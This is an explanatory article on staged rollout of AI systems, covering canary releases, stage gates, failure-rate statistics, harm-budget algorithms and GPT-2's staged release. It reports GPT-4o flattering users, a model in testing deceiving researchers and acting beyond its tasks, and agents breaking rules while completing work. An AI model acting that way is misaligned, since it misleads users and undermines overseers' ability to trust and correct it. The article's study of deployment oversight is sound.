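# Phased fielding and post-deployment performance thresholds for AI systems

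## What phased fielding and performance thresholds are

Phased fielding means putting an AI system into use in stages. Each stage reaches more people, functions or settings than the last, and whether it begins depends on results from the stage before. A post-deployment performance threshold is a limit that the operator sets in advance for something measured while the system is in use, such as its error rate. When the measurement crosses the limit, someone has to intervene, withdraw the system or retrain it. Companies and public bodies apply versions of both practices to chatbots, driverless cars and medical software.

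OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that the company released in stages and began withdrawing within days. The new version did well on offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test questions. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people react to a new version and an old one, and they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' response. The release to everyone began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback (the return of users to an earlier version),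 which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The release had a small first stage, but it did not catch the fault. OpenAI's A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. None of these tracked sycophancy, and a flattering model can do well on all of them. The speed of the rollout also mattered, because OpenAI took about a day to go from a small group to everyone and then needed two more days of monitoring to recognise the problem.

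### How a stage gate and a performance threshold fit together

Exposure is the number of users, sessions or decisions that a system reaches at a given stage. A stage gate is a stated condition that the system must meet before its operator increases exposure or adds to the system's abilities. The system must also meet a performance threshold to remain in use at all.

Suppose a hospital tries out software that summarises patients' records, starting on one ward. The hospital might set a gate, under which the software will go to five wards once doctors have found serious errors in fewer than one summary in 200 over a month. It might also set a performance threshold, under which staff go back to writing the summaries themselves if the rate of serious errors in any week passes one in 50. If the rate is between the two figures, the software stays on the one ward.

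The two rules also work differently when evidence is missing. If doctors check too few summaries to estimate the error rate, the gate stays shut, which is the cautious result, because it opens only on evidence that the software is doing well. But the software also keeps running, because the threshold is crossed only on evidence that it is doing badly. A threshold therefore protects people only if someone is measuring performance.

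By this standard, OpenAI had no threshold for launching or withdrawing its April 2025 update, at least for sycophancy. It weighed several signals to judge whether to launch, and it withdrew the update when the model's behaviour "wasn't meeting our expectations". Its account mentions no figure set beforehand that would have forced either decision.

A *capability* threshold is a level of dangerous ability, named in a developer's safety framework, that calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or adding a classifier that blocks certain requests. A system usually crosses a performance threshold by working badly, but it crosses a capability threshold by working well. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical"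 threshold for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI therefore limited it at first to businesses, to give them time to address vulnerabilities.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Tests before release stop some systems. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT‑6.1 Astra the following month. In internal testing the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A fault found before release does the least harm, because no customer has encountered it yet. But "testing cannot tell us everything a model might do in a new situation," Fazl Barez of the University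 of Oxford said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

Real inputs differ from test inputs. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, says deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Its simplest example is a vision model that mislabels an object because no such object was in its training data. Even a test set that matches real conditions at release may stop matching them later because of drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs or in how those inputs relate to correct outputs.

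With most machines, engineers can infer performance in untested conditions from results in tested ones. If an aircraft handles well at two speeds, they can usually say something about the speeds in between. The Department of Defense points out that this works only when testers can describe the system's performance envelope, and that machine learning lacks the theory needed to describe it. Small changes in input can cause chaotic changes in output. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, and adds that developers often change a system's configuration so quickly that earlier test results are hard to apply to the new version.

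A fault that occurs in one session in a million will probably not appear in a test of ten thousand sessions, but it will appear daily in a product that handles millions of sessions a day.

People also use AI systems in ways that no test plan would have listed. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model that proves good at giving convincing medical advice, although nobody built it for that or checked whether the advice was accurate. They suggest that developers look for such uses in publications, online forums and the traffic to their own services.

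A small first stage of phased fielding may not reveal faults that arise only at larger scale. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that tests of single AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cannot always predict how a group of them will behave, because the size of the group can change the outcome.

### What a stage can limit

An operator can hold back a system by limiting how many people it reaches, which abilities it has, and which users or settings it serves.

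The simplest way to phase fielding is to limit how many people use the new system at first. Software engineers do this with a canary release, in which they send a small share of live traffic to a new version and compare it with the old one. If they pick the share at random, the people in it resemble everyone else, so their results are a fair guide to what would happen to the rest.

Limiting an AI system's abilities reduces the harm that any one session can do. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a whitelist of permissions that restricts an AI system to the network connections, programs and data its operator has listed. The general weakness of this kind of stage is that it yields no direct evidence about the ability it withholds. If a company let an agent read a customer's calendar for a month before letting it send invitations, the company would learn a good deal about how the agent reads calendars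 but very little about how it sends invitations.

Developers can limit users or settings by starting with selected testers, people or organisations that get access before general release because of who they are, such as security firms or hospitals with staff to check the output. OpenAI announced that GPT‑6 Astra would go first to "a limited set of organizations" and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and customers of OpenAI's programming interface (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). That second step comes close to general availability, the point at which any ordinary customer can use a system. Selected testers don't represent the public well because they are more expert and usually better behaved. Developers still choose them when they are worried about misuse or when defenders need a head start.

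This assumes that the developer can still withdraw the system. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a staged release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer first offers access through its own servers and publishes the weights only once it is confident that the risk is small. After publication, the developer can't withdraw the model because other people hold copies.

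### What phased fielding is not

Phased fielding begins when somebody acts on a system's outputs. In pre-release testing, the developer chooses the inputs, and the outputs affect nobody outside. In shadow mode, the system receives real inputs, but the operator does not act on its outputs. For example, a car's software might decide when it would brake while a human drives, and engineers then study the moments when the two disagreed. Shadow mode is a good way to find errors on real inputs at almost no risk, but it cannot show how people respond to a system. It also works poorly for conversation, because what a user types next depends on the answer they have just read.

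In a pilot, an office might use the system for three months, write a report and then decide what to do. If nobody has said beforehand what result would justify going further, the pilot has no stage gate, and the office may go ahead because of enthusiasm or a signed contract. Releases that widen on a schedule, whatever the results, also lack a stage gate. The sentence Willison quotes about GPT‑6 Astra contains a promise of wider access "over the coming days" but no condition for it, though OpenAI may have had one internally.

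### Where the practice comes from

"Fielding" is a military word for getting equipment to the units that will use it. In the US Air Force's traditional process, as the National Academies describe it, developmental testing checks whether an aircraft or weapon meets its technical specification. Representative personnel then use it in operational testing, in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. A system that fails goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes is cleared for fielding. The system reaches "initial operating capability" when an ordinary unit can use it effectively and "full operational capability" when it can perform all its missions, often several years later. The master plan for the tests contains thresholds and decision points, so phased fielding and performance thresholds both predate AI.

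The National Academies also judge that this sequence, which served aircraft well for 70 years, fails for AI because it treats testing as something that ends. The Department of Defense now calls for testing "that continues even after fielding", and under its *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a system that has changed beyond what an earlier senior review approved goes through a new review before it is fielded. But the Pentagon's current AI strategy, as War on the Rocks describes it, requires frontier models to be adopted within 30 days of their release and lets a board waive testing requirements that are not in statute.

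Canary releases come from software and are named after the canaries that miners carried underground because bad air overcame the birds before it overcame people. They suit products that run on the maker's own servers, where an engineer can move users between versions in minutes.

Phased fielding resembles the way new drugs are tested and monitored. A new drug typically goes to a few dozen volunteers to check safety and dose, then to perhaps a few hundred patients, then to hundreds or thousands in a controlled comparison. After approval, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects. In both cases, exposure is smallest when people know least, each phase has to produce results before the next begins, and monitoring continues afterwards because even a large trial misses rare effects.

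The comparison with drug trials breaks down in several places. A drug stays the same molecule throughout testing and sale, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year, and evidence about one version applies only loosely to the next. A regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale, but language model developers mostly decide for themselves, which is why Barez, while welcoming OpenAI's decision on GPT‑6.1 Astra, asked for independent oversight of such choices. Trial volunteers also give consent, while OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance, which it expected to be subtle. Finally, a drug mostly harms the person who takes it, but a model that helps someone break into computers harms people who have never used it, so limiting the number of users does not limit the number of people harmed.

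### The Australian government's standard

Phased fielding is now part of official guidance. In July 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which advises the Australian government on digital technology, released a technical standard for government agencies that build, buy or use AI. Its numbered criteria are either required or recommended. An agency must satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard, but the accompanying notes are optional unless otherwise specified.

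Criterion 117 in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35* requires agencies to "apply strategies for phased roll-out". The note beneath it suggests splitting traffic between the current and new versions (a canary release) or starting with a subset of users, to find problems before full deployment. *Statement 36* covers rollback, *Statement 37* covers alerts and *Statement 38* covers monitoring.

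| What the standard asks for | Criterion | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Phased roll-out | 117 | Required |
| Operators who understand when, why and how to intervene | 129 | Required |
| Monitoring of performance and drift against pre-defined metrics | 130 | Required |
| Rollback to the last stable version, automatic after a pre-defined critical failure | 123 | Recommended |
| Thresholds and other triggers for each level of alert | 125 | Recommended |

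The required criteria call for stages and measurement but do not clearly require agencies to link the two. An agency could send a tenth of its traffic to a new system, monitor the agreed metrics and expand use on a schedule without ever writing down a value that would delay the next stage or trigger a withdrawal. Criterion 129 comes closest to requiring such a value, since operators would struggle to know when to intervene without some limit in mind, but that limit could be a matter of judgement. The standard also has limited force, since the agency's announcement says that others are "encouraged" to begin applying it, and it serves only as guidance for pilots and early experiments.

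The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) gives more attention to stopping systems in its addendum on AI agents, announced in June 2026. The addendum provides for authorised staff to watch a system in real time and to pause or stop it if risks emerge. The agency also recommends continuous monitoring for drift, and shutdown mechanisms that restore the last known safe state. Because restoring the software does not undo an email an agent has sent or a payment it has made, the addendum calls for approvals at defined points in the agent's work, before errors can cascade.

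## How fast to widen a release

How fast an operator can safely widen a release depends on what the operator can learn at each stage. Staying longer at a small stage helps less than it seems to, and it has drawbacks.

### What a small stage can detect

Suppose a new version fails in some unknown fraction p of sessions, and each session is independent of the others. The chance that n sessions all pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An operator who has seen no failures wants to know how high p could still be. At the usual 95% confidence level, the answer is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

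(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The hospital in the earlier example would widen its trial once doctors had found serious errors in fewer than one summary in 200. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below that figure, the doctors would have to check 600 summaries and find no serious errors. If they found one, they would need to check about 950 in total.

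A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a stage of 10,000 sessions, since 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 is 0.095. If the operator sees no fault at that stage and therefore opens the system to a million sessions, the fault will occur about ten times.

| Sessions in the stage | Upper bound on the failure rate if none fail | Chance that a 1-in-100,000 fault appears at least once |
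|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers recognise only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If nobody is measuring the fault, as with flattery in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT‑4o, adding sessions does not help. The figures also assume independent sessions, but an operator learns less from 10,000 sessions with 200 enthusiasts than from 10,000 sessions with 10,000 people.

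### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Counting failures wastes information, because a language model's answer to the same question varies between attempts. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this variation to forecast failures from samples in which none had occurred. They measured each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour, and then examined how the highest of these probabilities rose as the set of queries grew.

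The observed pattern is a power law. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest success probability among them shrinks by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds once in a million tries, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases take it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the worst query in 100,000 should succeed about once in 60 tries. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

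The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

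This improves on the rule of three, but only for behaviour that the developer has defined and can score. It also assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in use. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test (an early release to a limited group) can partly correct for a mismatch, but not for changes over time.

### The cost of going slowly

LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 online experiments a year when *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) looked at how its staff widened releases. On average, a new feature went through four stages of about six days each before it reached everyone, so a release took nearly a month. Staff used over 300 different sequences of stages in 2015 alone, and they kept features at 5% of users for about as long as at 50%.

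Time spent at a very small share of traffic produces little evidence. When an operator splits all its traffic between a new version and an old one, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the new version's share. The variance is lowest at 50%. Compared with that split, the margin of error is about 2.3 times as wide at 5% and about five times as wide at 1%. Waiting does not make up for this. At LinkedIn, one week at 10% was clearly more precise than two weeks at 5%, presumably because many of the second week's users were the same people as the first week's. Most of the LinkedIn staff who answered a poll thought the longer test was more likely to give a statistically significant result.

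Slow widening can do more harm than fast widening. Xu and colleagues describe a change that cuts revenue by 1%, an effect too small to detect at 10% of users even after two weeks. Those two weeks cost 1.4% of a day's revenue (10% of users × 14 days × 1%). Two days at 50% of users would cost 1% of a day's revenue and would reveal the problem.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system when the new version fixes a fault in the old one, since every extra week at a small stage leaves most users with the fault. But the reasoning holds in the revenue example because the loss is small, steady and recoverable. A fault in the new version that leaks private data harms a user the first time it occurs, and an operator would much rather it reached 1% of users than half of them.

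### Fixed schedules and adaptive ones

The simplest way to set the pace is by the calendar. Under Apple's *Release a version update in phases*, an app developer can send an update on the first day to a random 1% of users who have automatic updates turned on, then to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% on the seventh day. The developer can pause the rollout for up to 30 days in total. Anyone can download the new version manually at any time, so total exposure can exceed these percentages.

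This schedule has no stage gate, so its safety depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. If a fault first becomes visible on day four, when 10% of users have the update, and the developer takes two days to diagnose it before pausing the rollout, half of users will have the update by then.

LinkedIn's SQR framework, named for speed, quality and risk, bases the pace on results. Early stages exist only to limit damage, so a feature should pass through them as soon as the risk looks small. It should then stay at 50% for at least a week, where measurement is most precise. The framework defines the risk of widening to a share q of users as

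R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

where δ is the relative change in some metric among affected users, g(r) is the share of traffic that the feature touches, and h(q) is the share of users who would get it. Both shares have a minimum value, so that a very bad change counts as risky even if it reaches few people. Suppose a feature lowers a metric by 10% and touches a fifth of traffic. Giving it to 25% of users would lower the metric by 0.5% overall. If the company tolerates only 0.3%, the feature can go to 10% of users, the next size down on LinkedIn's list of stages. The risk formula ignores the sign of δ, because LinkedIn had seen apparent improvements turn out to be bad.

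Each day the algorithm scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly the data and any prior knowledge support the view that the risk is tolerable. It recommends the largest stage that qualifies if the score is above 0.83, recommends going no further if it is below 0.01, and waits if it is in between. The test is of a type designed for daily checking, which would otherwise raise the number of false alarms. These cut-offs allow up to a 20% chance of widening the release of a feature that is too risky and only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one. LinkedIn accepted that balance because it could spot bad experiments quickly. A developer worried about severe harm would want a much lower chance of widening a risky release and would accept a higher chance of holding back a safe one.

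SQR recommends widening a release after seven days even if there is still no clear answer. A strict stage gate would stay shut until there was evidence. SQR's rule is sensible for a change of font but poor for catching a rare and serious fault, because such a fault would have no visible effect during a week at a small stage.

Xu and colleagues replayed the algorithm on 484 past experiments that had spent at least a week at 50%. After one day at 5%, it would have widened 58% of them, and a full week of data would have led to the same recommendation every time. In a replay of the whole process from 1% upwards, 71% reached the 50% stage in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. Xu and colleagues measured speed and consistency in the replay but did not check the recommendations against a separate record of which features had done harm.

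### Widening a release within a harm budget

SQR sets no limit on the total harm a release may do across all its stages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) starts from such a limit and calculates how many users each stage can include. The operator chooses a metric that gives every user a score. The total harm is the sum, over everyone who gets the new version, of their score with it minus the score they would have had with the old one. No user has both versions at once, so the algorithm estimates this sum by comparing the new version's users with a randomly chosen control group.

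The operator then sets a negative budget B and a tolerated probability δ of exceeding it. The paper's simulations use a B of −500 points, a δ of 5%, and ten stages of 500 users each.

The operator then divides that 5% among the stages. If a release that is still within budget has at most a probability Δ of exceeding it at each stage, its chance of staying within budget through all ten is at least (1 − Δ)^10. Setting this equal to 0.95 gives Δ = 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.51% per stage. An operator can also divide the probability unevenly, or hold back part of the budget for later stages, which helps if engineers expect to improve the product during the release.

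The algorithm also needs a starting belief about each version's average score. The simulations use a deliberately vague one, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100. Individual scores vary around the average with variance 10. As results arrive, standard Bayesian updating narrows the belief. After n users on a version, the variance of the belief about its average is

1 / (1/100 + n/10)

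and the new central estimate is a weighted mean of the starting belief and the observed average, with the data soon outweighing the belief. The algorithm then picks the largest group, up to half the users in that stage, for which the probability of breaking the budget stays below 0.51%.

At the first stage there are no results, so the expected cost is zero and only uncertainty matters. For a group of m users, the variance of the total cost is

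100m² + 100m² + 10m + 10m = 200m² + 20m

The squared terms come from not knowing the two averages. An error in an average repeats for every user, so its effect grows with the size of the group. The other terms come from differences between individuals, which partly cancel out. A normal distribution has 0.51% of its probability more than 2.57 standard deviations below the mean, so 500 points must be at least 2.57 standard deviations, which requires a variance of at most about 37,900. The variance is 34,060 with 13 users and 39,480 with 14, so the first group is 13 users out of 500.

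Almost all of that caution comes from uncertainty about the averages. If the operator had good reason to start with a variance of 1 for each average instead of 100, the same calculation would allow 132 users.

The second stage can be much larger. Suppose the 13 users average a score of 0 and the 487 on the old version average 1, so the new version seems to lower scores by a point per user. The variance of the belief about the new version's average falls from 100 to about 0.76. Solving the same inequality with the updated figures gives a group of 139. After that stage, the expected total loss would be 152 points, and the 348 points left in the budget would cover 2.57 standard deviations of uncertainty.

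The algorithm expands a version's release tenfold when the evidence suggests that it is worse than the old one. It does this because it is designed to reach the 50% stage as fast as the budget allows, so that people can make a well-informed decision about launching. At one point per user, the budget covers about 500 users in all. When no group size satisfies the bound, the algorithm sets the group size to zero.

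An operator that has never written down how much harm it will accept may be able to use the method in reverse, to work out the budget its release schedule implies. Li and colleagues compared the method's output with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, simulating the individual data for privacy reasons. The company's data scientists had chosen their schedule without an explicit budget, but it roughly matched the method's schedule for a budget of 1,500 points with a 1% tolerance and most of the budget held back at first.

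### Where the guarantee fails

Li, Mao and Bojinov, in *Balance Risk and Reward*, the conference version of the paper, give the results of 5,000 simulated releases for each of five settings. In four of them the new version was steadily worse by one point per user. (The text prints this as a gain, but the formulas for two of the settings give a loss.)

| How users' scores behaved | Releases that exceeded the budget (5% allowed) |
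|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 1.22% |
| Normal, with each user's two scores correlated | 1.52% |
| Only two possible scores | 1.30% |
| Extreme scores more common than in a normal distribution | 1.24% |
| Normal, with the new version getting worse at every stage | 18.28% |

The first four results are well inside the limit, partly because the early stages allow for effects far worse than one point per user, so most of their share of the 5% goes unused. The four figures are also similar, which suggests that the exact shape of the scores matters little once groups are large enough.

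In the last setting, the new version's average fell by a point from each stage to the next, and the release exceeded its budget more than three times as often as the operator had allowed. The algorithm sizes the next group from what earlier groups experienced. If results are getting worse, that estimate is always out of date and too optimistic, which makes the next group too large. Li and colleagues expected this failure, since their guarantee requires the effect to stay roughly constant or improve.

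The assumption that results from one stage will hold in the next is often fair for a new button on a website, but much weaker for AI systems. Users bring them new kinds of problem as they come to trust them, as OpenAI found when people turned to ChatGPT for personal advice. People who want to misuse a model learn which requests get through and tell others. Choosing users at random makes each group resemble the public at that moment, but the public may use the system differently a month later. Giving more weight to recent results would help with a gradual decline but do little about a sudden one.

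The algorithm also assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users have. AI agents that trade with one another, or write code that other people's agents then build on, would break that assumption.

A budget for average outcomes is a poor way to limit catastrophic harm, even if nothing changes over time. Suppose a new version improves each session by 0.2 points but once in 100,000 sessions causes a disaster worth 10,000 points. The disaster lowers the average by only 0.1 points, so the new version still has a better average than the old one. Ten stages with at most 250 users each, at one session per user, have a 2.5% chance of including the disaster. The data would almost certainly show a mild improvement, the algorithm would widen the release, and the first disaster would do twenty times the harm the budget allows. Li and colleagues' extension accepts other measures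 of harm, such as the worst effect across several metrics. That lets an operator count severe outcomes more heavily, but the estimate of how often they happen still has to come from the data or from the starting belief, and here the data would almost certainly include no disasters.

### Canary releases for language models and agents

Most published advice on canary releases for language models is simpler than either algorithm. In *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a canary runs for a fixed "soak window", after which the operator promotes the new version to all traffic or rolls it back. For changes to a model's prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running a canary on 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours and rolling back immediately if quality-check results or user satisfaction decline.

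Releasing to 5% of sessions for 24 hours can rule out rarer faults on a larger service. With 20,000 sessions a day, the release covers 1,000 sessions, and seeing no failures rules out only faults more common than about 3 in 1,000. With 20 million sessions a day, it covers a million sessions, and seeing no failures rules out faults more common than about 3 in a million. An operator would do better to choose the failure rate it needs to rule out, then calculate how many sessions that requires.

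Operators also have to choose what to compare between versions. Alibaba's engineers test changes to the software that runs the company's language models and then put them into a limited production rollout. According to *RTP-LLM* (2026), they compare error rates, abnormal outputs, response times and resource use with the version already in service, and the rollout pauses if the new version does worse. These measures catch crashes and garbled text well but are less likely to catch fluent answers that are slightly worse.

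Anthropic has twice had trouble detecting that kind of decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that intermittently worsened Claude's answers from August to early September 2025. At first the company could not easily tell users' complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, its programming agent, complained about quality for six weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three separate changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users' symptoms varied widely. Overlapping releases of this kind make a canary's results harder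 to interpret, because the "old version" in one comparison may contain another harmful change. According to InfoQ, Anthropic has promised soak periods and more gradual rollouts.

Some faults take time to appear. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) analyses a real canary test for out-of-memory errors, in which devices joined as people opened an app. A program that slowly uses up memory looks healthy on a device that joined ten minutes ago. An agent that fails only late in a long task would also look healthy at first, so a soak window should last longer than the longest job the operator cares about.

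Drift also makes a new version harder to evaluate when that version was released in response to drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data are still shifting during the comparison, and that the same drift may have corrupted the data used to retrain the model. Running both versions side by side removes the part of the shift that affects them equally, but the version that performs better this week may not next week.

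Agents need more preparation before a canary begins, because they act on what they produce. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested agent upgrades first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then in shadow mode. Shadow mode revealed an average of 17 departures from policy per simulated run that the sandbox had missed, along with 8 cases of unstable retrying, which never appeared in the sandbox. The canary also needs to track how agents behave, since an agent can break rules while completing a task successfully. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes spikes in rule violations and unusual tool calls among the triggers for a rollback.

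An agent's "version" is also harder to define. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts the agent's prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies as part of it. An engineer who restores last week's model but leaves this week's permissions in place creates a combination that nobody has tested.

Some agents now propose changes to themselves. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) would freeze each proposed change, audit it and run it as a canary before making it permanent, with a stop condition and a named authority who can apply it. If the agent adapts again during the canary, the new version normally starts over as a new candidate. This is stricter and slower than the approach of Li and colleagues, who allow changes during a release and carry the remaining budget forward. An agent that revised itself every day would never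 complete a two-day soak. The paper suggests that a simple split of traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. For agents with more power, the canary can limit permissions or what the agent may execute.

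## Releasing a system with some abilities withheld

In a limited capability release, the developer puts a system into use but holds back some of its abilities, then adds them in later stages. This controls what people can do with the system, whereas a canary release controls how many people use a new version.

Developers can hold back abilities in several ways. They can publish a smaller, weaker model before the full one, or run the model on their own servers before publishing its weights. They can leave out features that extend the model, such as tools for controlling other software, or fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data. They can also release the full model behind strict safeguards and loosen them over time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through its own interface and gave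 programmers direct access seven months later.

### GPT-2: four sizes over nine months

OpenAI announced GPT‑2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It had trained four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (weights), but published only the smallest because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. In May it began calling this approach a "staged release" (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger models tend to write more reliably, so OpenAI could study a small one before deciding whether to release the next.

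| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper | – |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT‑2's text | 6.91 |

Four outside institutions studied GPT‑2 between releases. Cornell University tested whether readers believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect the text after someone fine-tuned the model. OpenAI's model agreement barred partners from passing GPT‑2 on and required them to give an update every four weeks. OpenAI had 30 days to review a manuscript and could block it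 only on safety grounds.

The credibility scores come from researchers at Cornell. In their first study, they picked out the most readable news stories that GPT‑2 had written. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger models credible about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. The follow-up study used stories that had not been hand-picked, since someone producing propaganda in bulk would not check every story. Readers often noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

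OpenAI treated the small gap between the two largest models, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the last one. The gap shows how little the last release added, but not that the release before it was safe. If a developer judged every release this way, many small increases could add up to a large one.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT‑2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced consistent propaganda for each. An existing detector, GROVER, missed most of this text but almost never mislabelled human writing. A few flagged posts from one account would therefore still be grounds for suspicion.

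OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which the company judged too low to rely on alone. Suppose one post in 100 is machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of both machine-written and human-written posts. Among 10,000 posts, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one flagged post in six will be machine-written.

OpenAI also watched public forums for misuse. It found some talk of using GPT‑2 for spam and phishing, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no code or working attempts. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

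The closest thing to a stage gate was OpenAI's statement that real-world misuse would affect the timing of its releases. By November other organisations had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that other developers would have an example of a complete staged release.

### Whom the delay held back

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT‑2 in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and say that neither student had worked on language models before. The students also had to rebuild the training data, and people were still downloading their dataset nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown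 graduate students* (2023). Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT‑2 but decided against publishing after talking to researchers.

Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT‑2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting text they had generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to copy, though it might set a precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members include OpenAI, called the staged release a useful experiment because it had made researchers debate when and how to publish.

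OpenAI's detection results support only part of Cohen's argument. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it outperformed one built on a GPT‑2 of similar size. Defenders could therefore detect GPT‑2's text without using GPT‑2. They needed samples from the largest model, because detectors trained on small models' text did worse on large models' text, but OpenAI had published such samples in May. Cohen's point is stronger for fine-tuned models. One of OpenAI's simpler detectors fell to 76% accuracy when GPT‑2 was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, and researchers could not study that problem in the largest model without its weights.

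*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) addresses the dispute by calculating how likely each group is to still lack a substitute for the withheld model. Each group builds, steals or buys a substitute at some rate λ per year, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, an attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance, so withholding holds back defenders more often. Casual wrongdoers have a rate close to zero, so nearly all of them would still lack one.

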